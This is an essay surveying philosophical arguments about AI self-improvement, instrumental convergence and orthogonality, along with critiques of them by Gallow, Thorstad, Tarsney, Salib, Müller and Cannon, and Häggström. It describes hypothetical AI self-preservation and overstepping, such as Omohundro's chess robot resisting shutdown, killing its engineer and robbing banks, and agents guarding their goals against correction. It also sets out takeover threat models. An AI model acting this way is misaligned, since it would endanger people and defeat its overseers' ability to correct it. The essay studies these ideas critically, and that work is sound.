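# Philosophical criticisms of the self-improvement drive and instrumental convergence

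## The argument that AI agents will seek to improve themselves

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, argued that almost any sufficiently capable AI agent would have reason to make itself more capable, whatever its builders had made it for. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions because they serve a goal. The predicted tendency is called the self-improvement drive. It is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, the broader claim that agents with very different ultimate goals are likely to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival, self-improvement and resources. Both ideas are prominent in the debate over whether advanced AI could endanger humanity because, if correct, they would allow people to predict some of a machine's behavior before knowing its goal.

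The argument depends on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and pursues an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve a final one. If someone is saving money to sail round the world, the voyage is her final goal and the money is an instrumental one. If a friend lent her a stocked boat, she would have no further reason to save.

### Omohundro's reasoning

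*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in conference proceedings in 2008, used "drives" to mean tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the revised transcript of a ten-minute lecture on the paper, gave the argument in its simplest form.

The argument requires very few assumptions about the machine. An intelligent system, in Omohundro's sense, tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it is built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Once the system is powerful enough, it can also change its own software and hardware, and the effects of those changes last. For example, a chess program that finds a good move benefits in one game, but if it finds a faster way of searching for moves, it will play better in every game from then on. So a system that ranks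 its options by how much each advances its goal will often rank self-modification near the top.

Suppose an agent's final goal is to produce as many units of something as it can. It makes 100 a day and has 1,000 days left, so without an upgrade it will make 100,000. If it instead spends 10 days making itself 5 percent faster, it will make 105 a day for the remaining 990 days, or 103,950 in total. The extra 3,950 units are its only reason to upgrade, so it needs no built-in preference for speed. That reason disappears when too little time is left. With T days remaining, upgrading increases total output only if 105 × (T − 10) is greater than 100 × T, which means T must be greater than 210. With 200 days left, the agent would make 19,950 units if it upgraded and 20,000 if it did not.

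Self-modification lasts, so a change that subtly altered the system's goals might make it act against its present goals for the rest of its existence. In the illustration, a 4 percent chance that the upgrade would ruin the agent's goal, so that it made nothing useful afterwards, would lower the expected total to 99,792 and wipe out the gain. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves in detail before they change anything. He also expects them to make their goals explicit, since later versions will also seek to modify themselves, and those changes should serve the goals the system has now. In this report, goal preservation means acting to keep one's present final goals from being changed. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and acquires, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion, the goal of burning them, which is almost the worst thing that could happen to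 it by the standard of its original goal.

Omohundro describes the goals of a fully developed system as a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. According to the expected utility theorem from economics, as he presents it, an agent must act as if it were maximising its average utility, weighted by probability, or it can lose resources for nothing in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel without ever being better off by her own standards. Markets and natural selection create pressure to remove only those irrationalities that some competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for all of them, and Omohundro thinks it would have an incentive to remove them.

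Omohundro thinks it is hopeless to forbid a system from modifying itself. If changing its code would serve its goals, the system will try to get around any barrier its builders put in place. Even a system designed to be averse to changing its own code could build a second agent that runs the improved program. This is slightly at odds with his definition of a drive as something that designers can counteract. He seems to mean that they can counteract it through the system's goals. He wants human values built in from the start, so that a system that improves itself does so in pursuit of goals people can live with.

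He also attached limits to the argument that summaries often omit. It covers "almost every sufficiently powerful" system, not all of them, and a system will remove its irrationalities only if doing so is "not too expensive". There are also three unusual cases in which a system would want to change its own utility function. The function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the system for the time its stored utility function is zero. The function might use so much memory that deleting rarely used parts is worthwhile. Or the system might benefit from adopting a real desire for retaliation and showing it to an opponent, because a credible threat can deter an attack.

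Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an advance excerpt from a 2014 journal paper, applies these arguments to a chess-playing robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot acquires the instrumental goal of staying plugged in. If it believes that its engineer will keep trying to unplug it, it has reason to kill the engineer, since its utility function doesn't penalize murder. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist an engineer who wanted it to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The robot only has to develop better search algorithms once to benefit from them for the rest of its lifetime, so it has reason to find them early and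 eventually to redesign itself completely.

The example depends heavily on the robot's goal being open-ended. A robot whose goal was to win a single game this afternoon would be in the position of the agent with 200 days left, or worse. Omohundro allows that even systems with open-ended goals might change them somewhat. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and one facing defeat in war might agree to a partial change of goals if the alternative were destruction.

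### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepted the underlying idea but objected to the word "drive". The word suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist, and nobody would say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, although most have good instrumental reasons to do so. He argued instead that agents with many different final goals, in many situations, have reasons to pursue certain things because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". He inferred that these instrumental values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". This is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom repeated almost word for word in *Superintelligence* (2014). He named five convergent goals and gave exceptions to each.

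| Convergent goal | Why it helps with most final goals | Where Bostrom expects it to weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | Software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy |
| Goal-content integrity (goal preservation) | An agent that keeps its goal will keep serving it | Promises to partners, other agents' wishes, wishes about one's own goals, storage costs |
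| Cognitive enhancement (self-improvement) | Better reasoning makes for better decisions | Good advice is at hand, or the improvement costs more than it returns |
| Technological perfection | The same inputs yield more of what the agent wants | Developing, learning and fitting in the technology costs too much |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power serve nearly any project | The agent lacks cheap means of getting or using them, or rivals already hold them |

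Bostrom is much more cautious about self-improvement than Omohundro. He grants that a clever bookmaker can drain money from an agent with incoherent beliefs, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, has little reason to make its beliefs coherent. Some agents do best with less intelligence. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom thinks cognitive enhancement has very high instrumental value in one special case, where the agent's final goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human level in practically every field). Such an agent could shape the whole future to its liking, so a gain in ability would be worth almost any sacrifice.

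He makes a stronger claim about resources, arguing that even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips might lead to endless acquisition. An agent that maximises expected utility could always use more resources to check again that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will keep checking if it has nothing better to do and if acquiring more resources doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about. The argument depends on both conditions, but it does show that an agent with a finite goal may still seek unlimited resources.

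This argument leaves open what an AI's final goals would be. Bostrom addresses that question with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". The name comes from geometry, with intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, or about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows minor exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, because it would probably not stay intelligent for long.

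By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can be called instrumental intelligence. The thesis is much easier to defend when intelligence means only that. Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, which is all the thesis requires. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at finding means and lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never motivate without a desire. His view would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it, because a strong enough standing desire could outweigh any motive that came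 from belief alone.

### From self-improvement to catastrophe

The third ingredient is older and dates to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The modern form of his prediction is the singularity hypothesis. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) defines it as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude (hundreds or thousands of times) more intelligent than the average human. Bostrom thought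 it highly likely that this rise, once under way, would take between minutes and years.

Good describes what the machine could do. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that it would have a reason to do it, because an agent with nearly any open-ended goal can gain from improving itself. In the earlier illustration, if another 5 percent upgrade were always available for another 10 days of work, the agent would do best to spend about 790 of its 1,000 days upgrading. It would end with roughly 991,000 units, nearly ten times what it could make without upgrades. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the eightieth improvement is as easy to find as the first.

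Bostrom's book puts these pieces together into a case for fearing that the "default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. He hedged the claim and, as J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence*, never set the argument out formally. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map by the philosopher Gregor Betz, has him calling catastrophe "a plausible default outcome". Put as premises, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

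1. An AI that improves itself may quickly become so intelligent that humans can no longer control it (the intelligence explosion).
2. Its final goal could be almost anything, and need not include human welfare (the orthogonality thesis).
3. With almost any final goal, it would have reason to gather resources without limit and to remove threats to itself (the instrumental convergence thesis).
4. Humans are a possible threat to it, and their bodies and their planet are resources.

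The argument needs Premise 3 to show that a machine indifferent to people would be dangerous. Otherwise, a superintelligence devoted to calculating the digits of pi might do so harmlessly. If Premise 3 is true, the machine would cooperate with people for as long as this yielded more digits, then turn on them once it expected more digits from their destruction. Premise 2 needs further support, because the orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligence with an inhuman goal is possible. To argue that a bad outcome is the default, Bostrom adds that a machine with a simple goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

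Proponents still make this argument. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI systems to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. They write that a superintelligence would want to improve itself to find better solutions to all its other problems. They add a restriction familiar from Omohundro's work, that it would build better versions of itself only to the extent that it could ensure those versions kept its preferences.

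Critics have disputed three steps in the argument. Gallow disputes the inference that an agent will likely pursue whatever is useful to it, since a thing can be worth having but not worth what it takes to get it. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) dispute the inference that an intelligent agent will have fixed goals. They hold that general intelligence, meaning ability across all the domains in which humans think, would include thinking about which goals to have. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore disputes the same inference on other grounds. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come near human intelligence, but disputes the inference that machines that improve themselves will do so explosively.

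## Does rationality alone favour self-improvement?

The philosopher Gallow accepts much of the set-up of Bostrom's argument, including that a superintelligent machine would have goals and that people should treat those goals as a random draw from all possible goals unless its builders took great care. He then asks whether skill at choosing means would by itself make such a machine tend to pursue the items on Bostrom's list. He finds some tendency for it to keep its goals and to make choices that leave it more options later. He finds no tendency towards self-improvement, and a slight reason to expect the opposite.

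### Worth having but not worth getting

Gallow rejects Bostrom's inference that if something would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent will probably pursue it. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve his own goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It could make itself more intelligent first, but that would delay the milk and so work against its only goal.

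Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed that the costs of an upgrade can outweigh its benefits, so the dispute is about how often they do. Some people suggested to Gallow that these costs would be low for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires, an assumption the orthogonality thesis doesn't justify. His reply is only partly right, because the number of hours an upgrade takes doesn't depend on what the agent wants, although how much the agent minds losing them does.

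Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adopts Gallow's distinction and adds that agents usually have several goals at once. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also points out that an agent might pursue power but far too little of it to endanger humanity, so an argument for catastrophe has to show how much power the agent would pursue as well as that it would pursue power at all.

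### Goals drawn at random

Gallow doesn't rest his case on examples, since a defender of the thesis can always say that milk deliveries are unusual. He builds a model. He takes every complete way that history might go, which he calls a world, and gives each world W a number D(W) for how well it would satisfy the agent's desires. The expected utility of an act A, its average value weighted by probability, is

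EU(A) = Σ P(W|A) × D(W)

where P(W|A) is the probability of W on the supposition that the agent does A, and the sum runs over all worlds. A rational agent picks the act with the highest total.

Gallow then draws the numbers D(W) at random, under three conditions. The average value is the same for every world. Each value is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. The values are independent, so knowing how much the agent likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes another. He also assumes that the agent faces a "grand world" decision, in which no world could result from two different acts. "Cancer cured after an upgrade" and "cancer cured without one" are then separate worlds, each with its own randomly drawn value.

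These are the results that bear on self-improvement, with the numbers Gallow gives them:

- Proposition 3: For any two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A. In symbols, Pr[EU(A) > EU(B)] = Pr[EU(B) > EU(A)].
- Proposition 4: If all the values come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve), an act is more likely to be the best one available the less it leaves to chance. The measure is √(Σ P(W|A)²), which is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and shrinks as the probability spreads over more worlds.
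- Proposition 5: Among n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the one the agent chooses. That is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four.

Proposition 3 holds because the difference between two acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent numbers, each as likely to lie above its average as below. The sum is therefore as likely to be positive as negative. With three or more acts, however, some can still be more likely than others to be the best.

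Suppose an agent can do A or B, each of which leads to one certain world, or can enhance itself, which leads to one of four worlds with equal probability. The values of A and B are single draws from a bell curve. The value of enhancement is the average of four draws, so its spread is √(4 × 1/16), or half that of a single draw, because high and low draws partly cancel out. Enhancement is better than A half the time, but to be the best option it must be better than both A and B, and the better of those two is usually above average. Enhancement is therefore the best option about 28 percent of the time, compared with about 36 percent each for A and B. It is the worst option about 28 percent of the time and the middle one about 44 percent.

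Gallow thinks this is a reason against cognitive enhancement, because an agent can't know in advance what it will choose once it is smarter. But the effect is small. By Proposition 5, even if enhancement had a thousand possible outcomes, it would still be the best option at least a quarter of the time in this example.

### The biases Gallow finds

Goal preservation does better. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or adopt new desires that will certainly make it choose a. There are three worlds it might end in: a with its old desires, b with its old desires, and a with new ones. If it keeps its desires it can have the better of two draws, and if it changes them it gets the third. Gallow says only that it will keep them more than half the time. If all three values come from the same distribution, the probability is 2/3, since each world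 has an equal chance of being the best. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires goal preservation at all.)

The same reasoning favours acts that leave more choices open. For example, if an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game, it must wait on the first day to get any of the other nine. An agent with random desires will therefore wait on the first day nine times in ten.

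Gallow gives a case in which this apparent reason to stay alive instead favours risking death. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves it alive, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Every plan but one begins with pulling the trigger, so an agent that settles on a whole plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. If its plan runs to four rounds, its chance of surviving is (5/6)⁴, or about 48 percent.

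Even where a bias exists, it may not make the favoured act likely. Gallow notes that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but not at all likely to say either.

The bias towards open choices also complicates Gallow's point about enhancement. In the example above, luck decided which of four worlds the enhanced agent reached. If enhancement instead let the agent choose among them, it would be the best option whenever the most valuable of the six worlds was one of those four, which is 67 percent of the time instead of 28. Real self-improvement would presumably involve both luck and choice, since a cleverer agent is harder to predict and also better at getting what it wants. In the comments on his 2023 draft, Gallow accepted that the two biases compete in a case of this kind and said he had "no idea which of these biases will win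 out". He has therefore shown that rationality doesn't always favour self-improvement, but not whether it does in the decisions an AI would actually face.

### Goals with structure

Most criticism of the model targets its independence assumption. One commenter on the draft expected real goals to violate it "very strongly", since an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly. An agent that wants paperclips prefers 103,950 of them to 100,000, and spending a day on upgrades barely changes that preference. Gallow's model draws the value of each world independently, so the agent is as likely to prefer the smaller pile as the larger one. Resources are useful for many goals because many goals can be achieved to a greater or lesser degree, and the model leaves this out.

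However, adding structure need not refute Proposition 3. Another commenter pointed out that the problem is what the proposition compares. To simplify that commenter's example, suppose an agent has a million steps in which to move a single number up or down. Each step moves it by 0.01, or by 0.1 if the agent has spent its first step improving its technology. Half of all possible agents want the number as high as possible, and half want it as low as possible. One plan is to improve and then always go up, and another is to always go up without improving. Agents that want a high number prefer the first plan and agents that want a low number prefer the second, so each plan is preferred by half the agents, as Proposition 3 requires. Yet every agent's best plan begins with the improvement, because it lets the agent reach nearly 100,000 or −100,000, depending on which it wants, instead of 10,000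 or −10,000.

So two particular plans can be evenly matched even though nearly all the best plans start in the same way, and Omohundro and Bostrom need only the second point. The example favours their argument because its agents have open-ended goals, upgrading takes only one step in a million, and none of the agents object to it. An agent that wanted the number to be 5,000 at the end could achieve that without upgrading.

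Earlier formal models assumed much more structure than Gallow's. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied an agent that moves endlessly among a finite set of states and collects rewards that depend on the state, with later rewards counting for less. According to Thorstad, they understand power as the ability to achieve valuable states in the future, and aim to show that keeping options open promotes power for "most" reward functions. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2015), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares studied an agent that allocates resources among regions of its environment, with each allocation generating new resources for the next step. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney values both papers but objects that they assume a lot about the agent's goals and environment. Results that depend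 on such assumptions give limited support to a thesis about nearly all goals and situations.

Gallow instead objects that these models start from "small worlds", where different acts can lead to the same world. Consider an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi and must decide whether to carry on or take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms. It might prefer not to interrupt its calculations, and Gallow thinks we shouldn't rule that out by assumption when estimating how dangerous the agent is. He's right that an agent may care about how it reaches an outcome. That justifies giving different routes separate values, but not making those values independent. The agent could dislike interruptions and still prefer a trillion digits to a million by almost any route. Whether self-improvement is a convergent goal then depends largely on how strongly agents care about results compared with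 routes, and drawing every value independently can't settle that.

Tarsney does not assume independence. He assumes only that the random draw of goals favours no outcome in advance and excludes no range of goals, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. In his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same probability distributions over outcomes and some others. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands the range of distributions in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

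Self-improvement can count as power in this sense when it helps an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. An agent can always ignore information it gains for free, so it keeps every option it had before. Tarsney notes that this is closely connected to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

But gathering information almost always takes time or resources, and most choices close off some options while opening others. Tarsney accepts this, and proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An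 agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that only wants to bring about one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't tell which position an agent is more likely to prefer.

Tarsney expects the instrumental convergence thesis to be most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. This is close to Bostrom's special case of an agent that could become the first superintelligence. The thesis may predict little in a world with many agents, where seeking power is risky and no one can hope to get all of it.

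In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the argument goes wrong earlier, because its defenders never say what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that the act makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but Sharadin argues that this must mean more likely than under some particular alternative. If Brett has to choose between cooking people and cooking poison, cooking people promotes almost any goal he might have, but this is alarming only if he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources instead of none promotes almost any goal, but an AI will rarely have to choose between those two. The worrying claim is that extreme resources promote almost any goal better than moderate ones, and Sharadin says this is false of many goals. Someone with a dollar is as likely to succeed in buying a stick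 of gum right now as someone with a million. Sharadin is writing about resources, but one could also ask whether enormous improvements in intelligence promote most goals better than modest ones. Bostrom could reply that his agent that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips can always use more resources to become a little more certain. That may show that the agent has a reason to acquire them, but the reason could be extremely weak, as Sharadin suspects such reasons usually are.

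### Why an AI might fear its improved self

Peter Salib (2024), a law professor, accepts the standard case for fearing AI but argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that it also counts against the self-improvement drive. If people should fear a more capable system because it may not share their goals, an AI should fear its own improved version for the same reason. Salib gives the example of an AI whose builders rewarded it for making paperclips, but which came to care about bending metal. It trains a successor on the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to care about casting. The successor is better by the standard of the original reward, but the original AI would regard it as a disaster. Similarly, in a simple experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests and it learned to collect keys, even when it had more than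 it could use.

Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they can do anything about it. To recognise it, an AI needs only some awareness of its own goals and of how a successor's might differ, and it would need that awareness to improve itself deliberately anyway. Improving AI also requires expertise in machine learning, and making a successor share one's goals is harder still. He therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly human level, at least if the AIs had their way. An AI might not be safe copying itself either, because if it wanted to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copy would be a rival. Faster hardware is the safest improvement he considers, though he thinks even becoming much faster might change an agent's priorities.

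Salib's argument sets self-improvement against goal preservation, both of which Bostrom counts as convergent goals, and Gallow's model offers some support for goal preservation. Omohundro would probably answer that he had already allowed for the problem, since he expected such a system to study itself and make its goals explicit. Salib would reply that a modern AI can't simply copy out its goals. Its builders' reward function may be easy to read, but the goals it learned are scattered across billions of parameters. The AI also couldn't safely experiment on its own code and reverse any mistakes because, as Salib points out, a version with altered goals would have reason to keep them.

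The disagreement therefore depends on whether an AI could learn to read its own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of their online supplement, that AIs might eventually understand and edit their own parameters, or design a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. Salib agrees that an AI able to give its successor the right goals could improve itself without this risk. If he is right about everything else, the self-improvement drive would be delayed until an AI could do this, and that AI would then have the reasons to improve itself that Omohundro described.

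## Would an intelligent system keep a harmful goal?

Gallow found that an agent with random desires has some tendency to keep them. The argument for catastrophe requires a stronger claim, that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity could think about what it was doing and still go on destroying people to compute more digits of pi. Müller and Cannon think such a machine would question its goal. Loosemore thinks it would distrust the reasoning that led from the goal to the harm.

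### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon reduce the argument for existential risk to two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and humans would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They call Premise 1 the singularity claim. Unlike the singularity hypothesis, it doesn't specify how quickly intelligence would grow.

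Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In Premise 1 it means general intelligence, since a superintelligence is supposed to outdo humans in practically every field. In Premise 2 it means only instrumental intelligence, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, the orthogonality thesis would cover only that part of the machine's mind, and the rest might still lead it to change its goals.

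The obvious remedy is to use "intelligence" in one sense throughout, but if both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis is no longer plausible. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up. A defender of the thesis would have to hold that a superintelligence could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them as a result, or would fail to act on the revised goals. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so it is hard to see why a far more capable mind would not.

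But the human evidence is weaker than Müller and Cannon need. It shows that a generally intelligent being can give up a bad goal, while the orthogonality thesis claims only that such a being could keep one. Two patriots from rival countries, for example, can each reflect for a lifetime without changing sides. To refute the thesis, Müller and Cannon would have to show that enough intelligence guarantees a change of goal. Showing that it makes a change for the better likely would be enough to weaken the case for fearing AI, but they don't estimate how likely such a change is.

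Defenders of the thesis can instead use "intelligence" in its instrumental sense throughout. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defends the thesis but grants that "intelligence" has too many connotations, and that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be a better term. The dispute then becomes whether instrumental intelligence would be enough to make a machine dangerous.

### Stepping outside the game

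Müller and Cannon point out that machines with superhuman instrumental intelligence already exist. AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. They call the things a system treats as relevant its "frame". Omohundro's chess-playing robot becomes dangerous only when its frame extends beyond chess moves to electricity, money and its engineer.

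People often move between frames. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They count this ability to change frames as part of general intelligence. If a machine needs general intelligence to become dangerous, they argue, it should also be able to question its own goal.

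Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program and list the thoughts it could have according to the argument for catastrophe. It can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and it can conclude that it should kill all humans because that would improve its chances of winning. But it supposedly can't conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary and ask why a program that can realise that the off switch matters wouldn't also realise that it should reflect on its goal.

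One answer is that the off switch affects how many games the program wins, while the value of promises usually doesn't. A program could widen its frame to the whole universe and still evaluate everything in it by whether it helps or hinders winning. Müller and Cannon suspect that a machine couldn't do this extremely well without understanding people's intentions and ethical reflections. That seems right, but a machine could understand why people value promises without valuing them itself.

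Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is relativism about goals, the view that no goal is better than any other. A system could then not discover by reflection that one goal is better than another, and the orthogonality thesis would hold even for general intelligence. But they think a relativist could say only that human extinction is bad according to her own ethics, and could not even discuss the matter with someone who welcomed it. They also object that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption.

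The other assumption is that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. It might see that its goal was wrong but have no motivation to act differently, much as Bostrom suggested. Müller and Cannon doubt that this is possible and ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. In asking this, they overlook that the Go program would lack only *moral* motivation and would still be strongly motivated to win.

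They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They also allow that they may have made a mistake, or that there may be a better argument for existential risk.

### Judging a goal by the goal one has

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, though he is unsure how often it would. He also accepts that it would act on any new goal it adopted, because he takes an AI's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve. He denies only that reflection would often change the goal.

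Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips evaluates whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. By that standard, the better choice will nearly always be to keep its current goal, because that would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström uses the same idea to explain why the Go program would reach some conclusions and not others. He distinguishes between being able to consider a thought and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider any thought that a human can, but its greater intelligence should make it *less* likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, then it is also false that killing all humans has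 negative utility when the number of games won stays the same, and a program that reasons well would reject that thought too. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, provided that words like "better" and "utility" get their meaning from the agent's own goal.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, by some standard it already had. That may be true by definition, but it doesn't settle which of these two goals a real machine would have. People trying to build a paperclip-making machine might produce either one.

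Häggström's rule has an exception. A more powerful AI might capture the paperclip machine, read its code and order it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the machine obeys, the captor will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The machine would then rewrite its goal, because obeying leads to more paperclips. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a gentler example, in which an agent changes its goals to always honour contracts so that other agents will be more willing to deal with it.

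Such cases show that some statements of the argument for goal preservation are too strong. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, an agent that aims only to maximise its utility function will never choose an action that it predicts will alter that function, but the captured machine chooses such an action. Häggström notes that his exception depends on the machine's decision theory. It holds under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial theory developed partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

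Häggström's main concession is to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone happens to want. If the Ten Commandments were the objectively correct morality, the Go program might learn that killing people violates them and kill people anyway, because its goal concerns Go and not the commandments. Morality would stop it only if an objective morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it compelled the agent to obey. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he admits that if it holds, most of his reasoning fails. His answer to Lindenfors would also be somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of maximising paperclips, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

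Doubting moral realism doesn't commit him to the relativism that Müller and Cannon describe. He calls their picture of the relativist a "pretty bad straw man" and says that he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. An objective morality wouldn't necessarily save humanity either. If the correct morality required maximising pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might convert human bodies into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that conclusion.

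Häggström therefore treats the Tall Order as lowering the risk without removing it. He estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about 10 percent. He also describes an intermediate possibility, based on comments from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. The orthogonality thesis suggests that a machine could settle permanently on almost any goal, and the Tall Order suggests that it would always end up with the same one. Perhaps instead a limited number of goals survive reflection, and where a machine ends up depends on where it starts. This fits the human evidence better than either extreme, since people do revise their goals but don't all arrive at the same ones. Builders would still have to start the machine in the right place.

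### Can an agent rationally drop its goal?

Häggström assumes that an agent would have an instrumental reason to keep its goal. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis appeals only to means-rationality. But they argue that abandoning a goal doesn't mean failing to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

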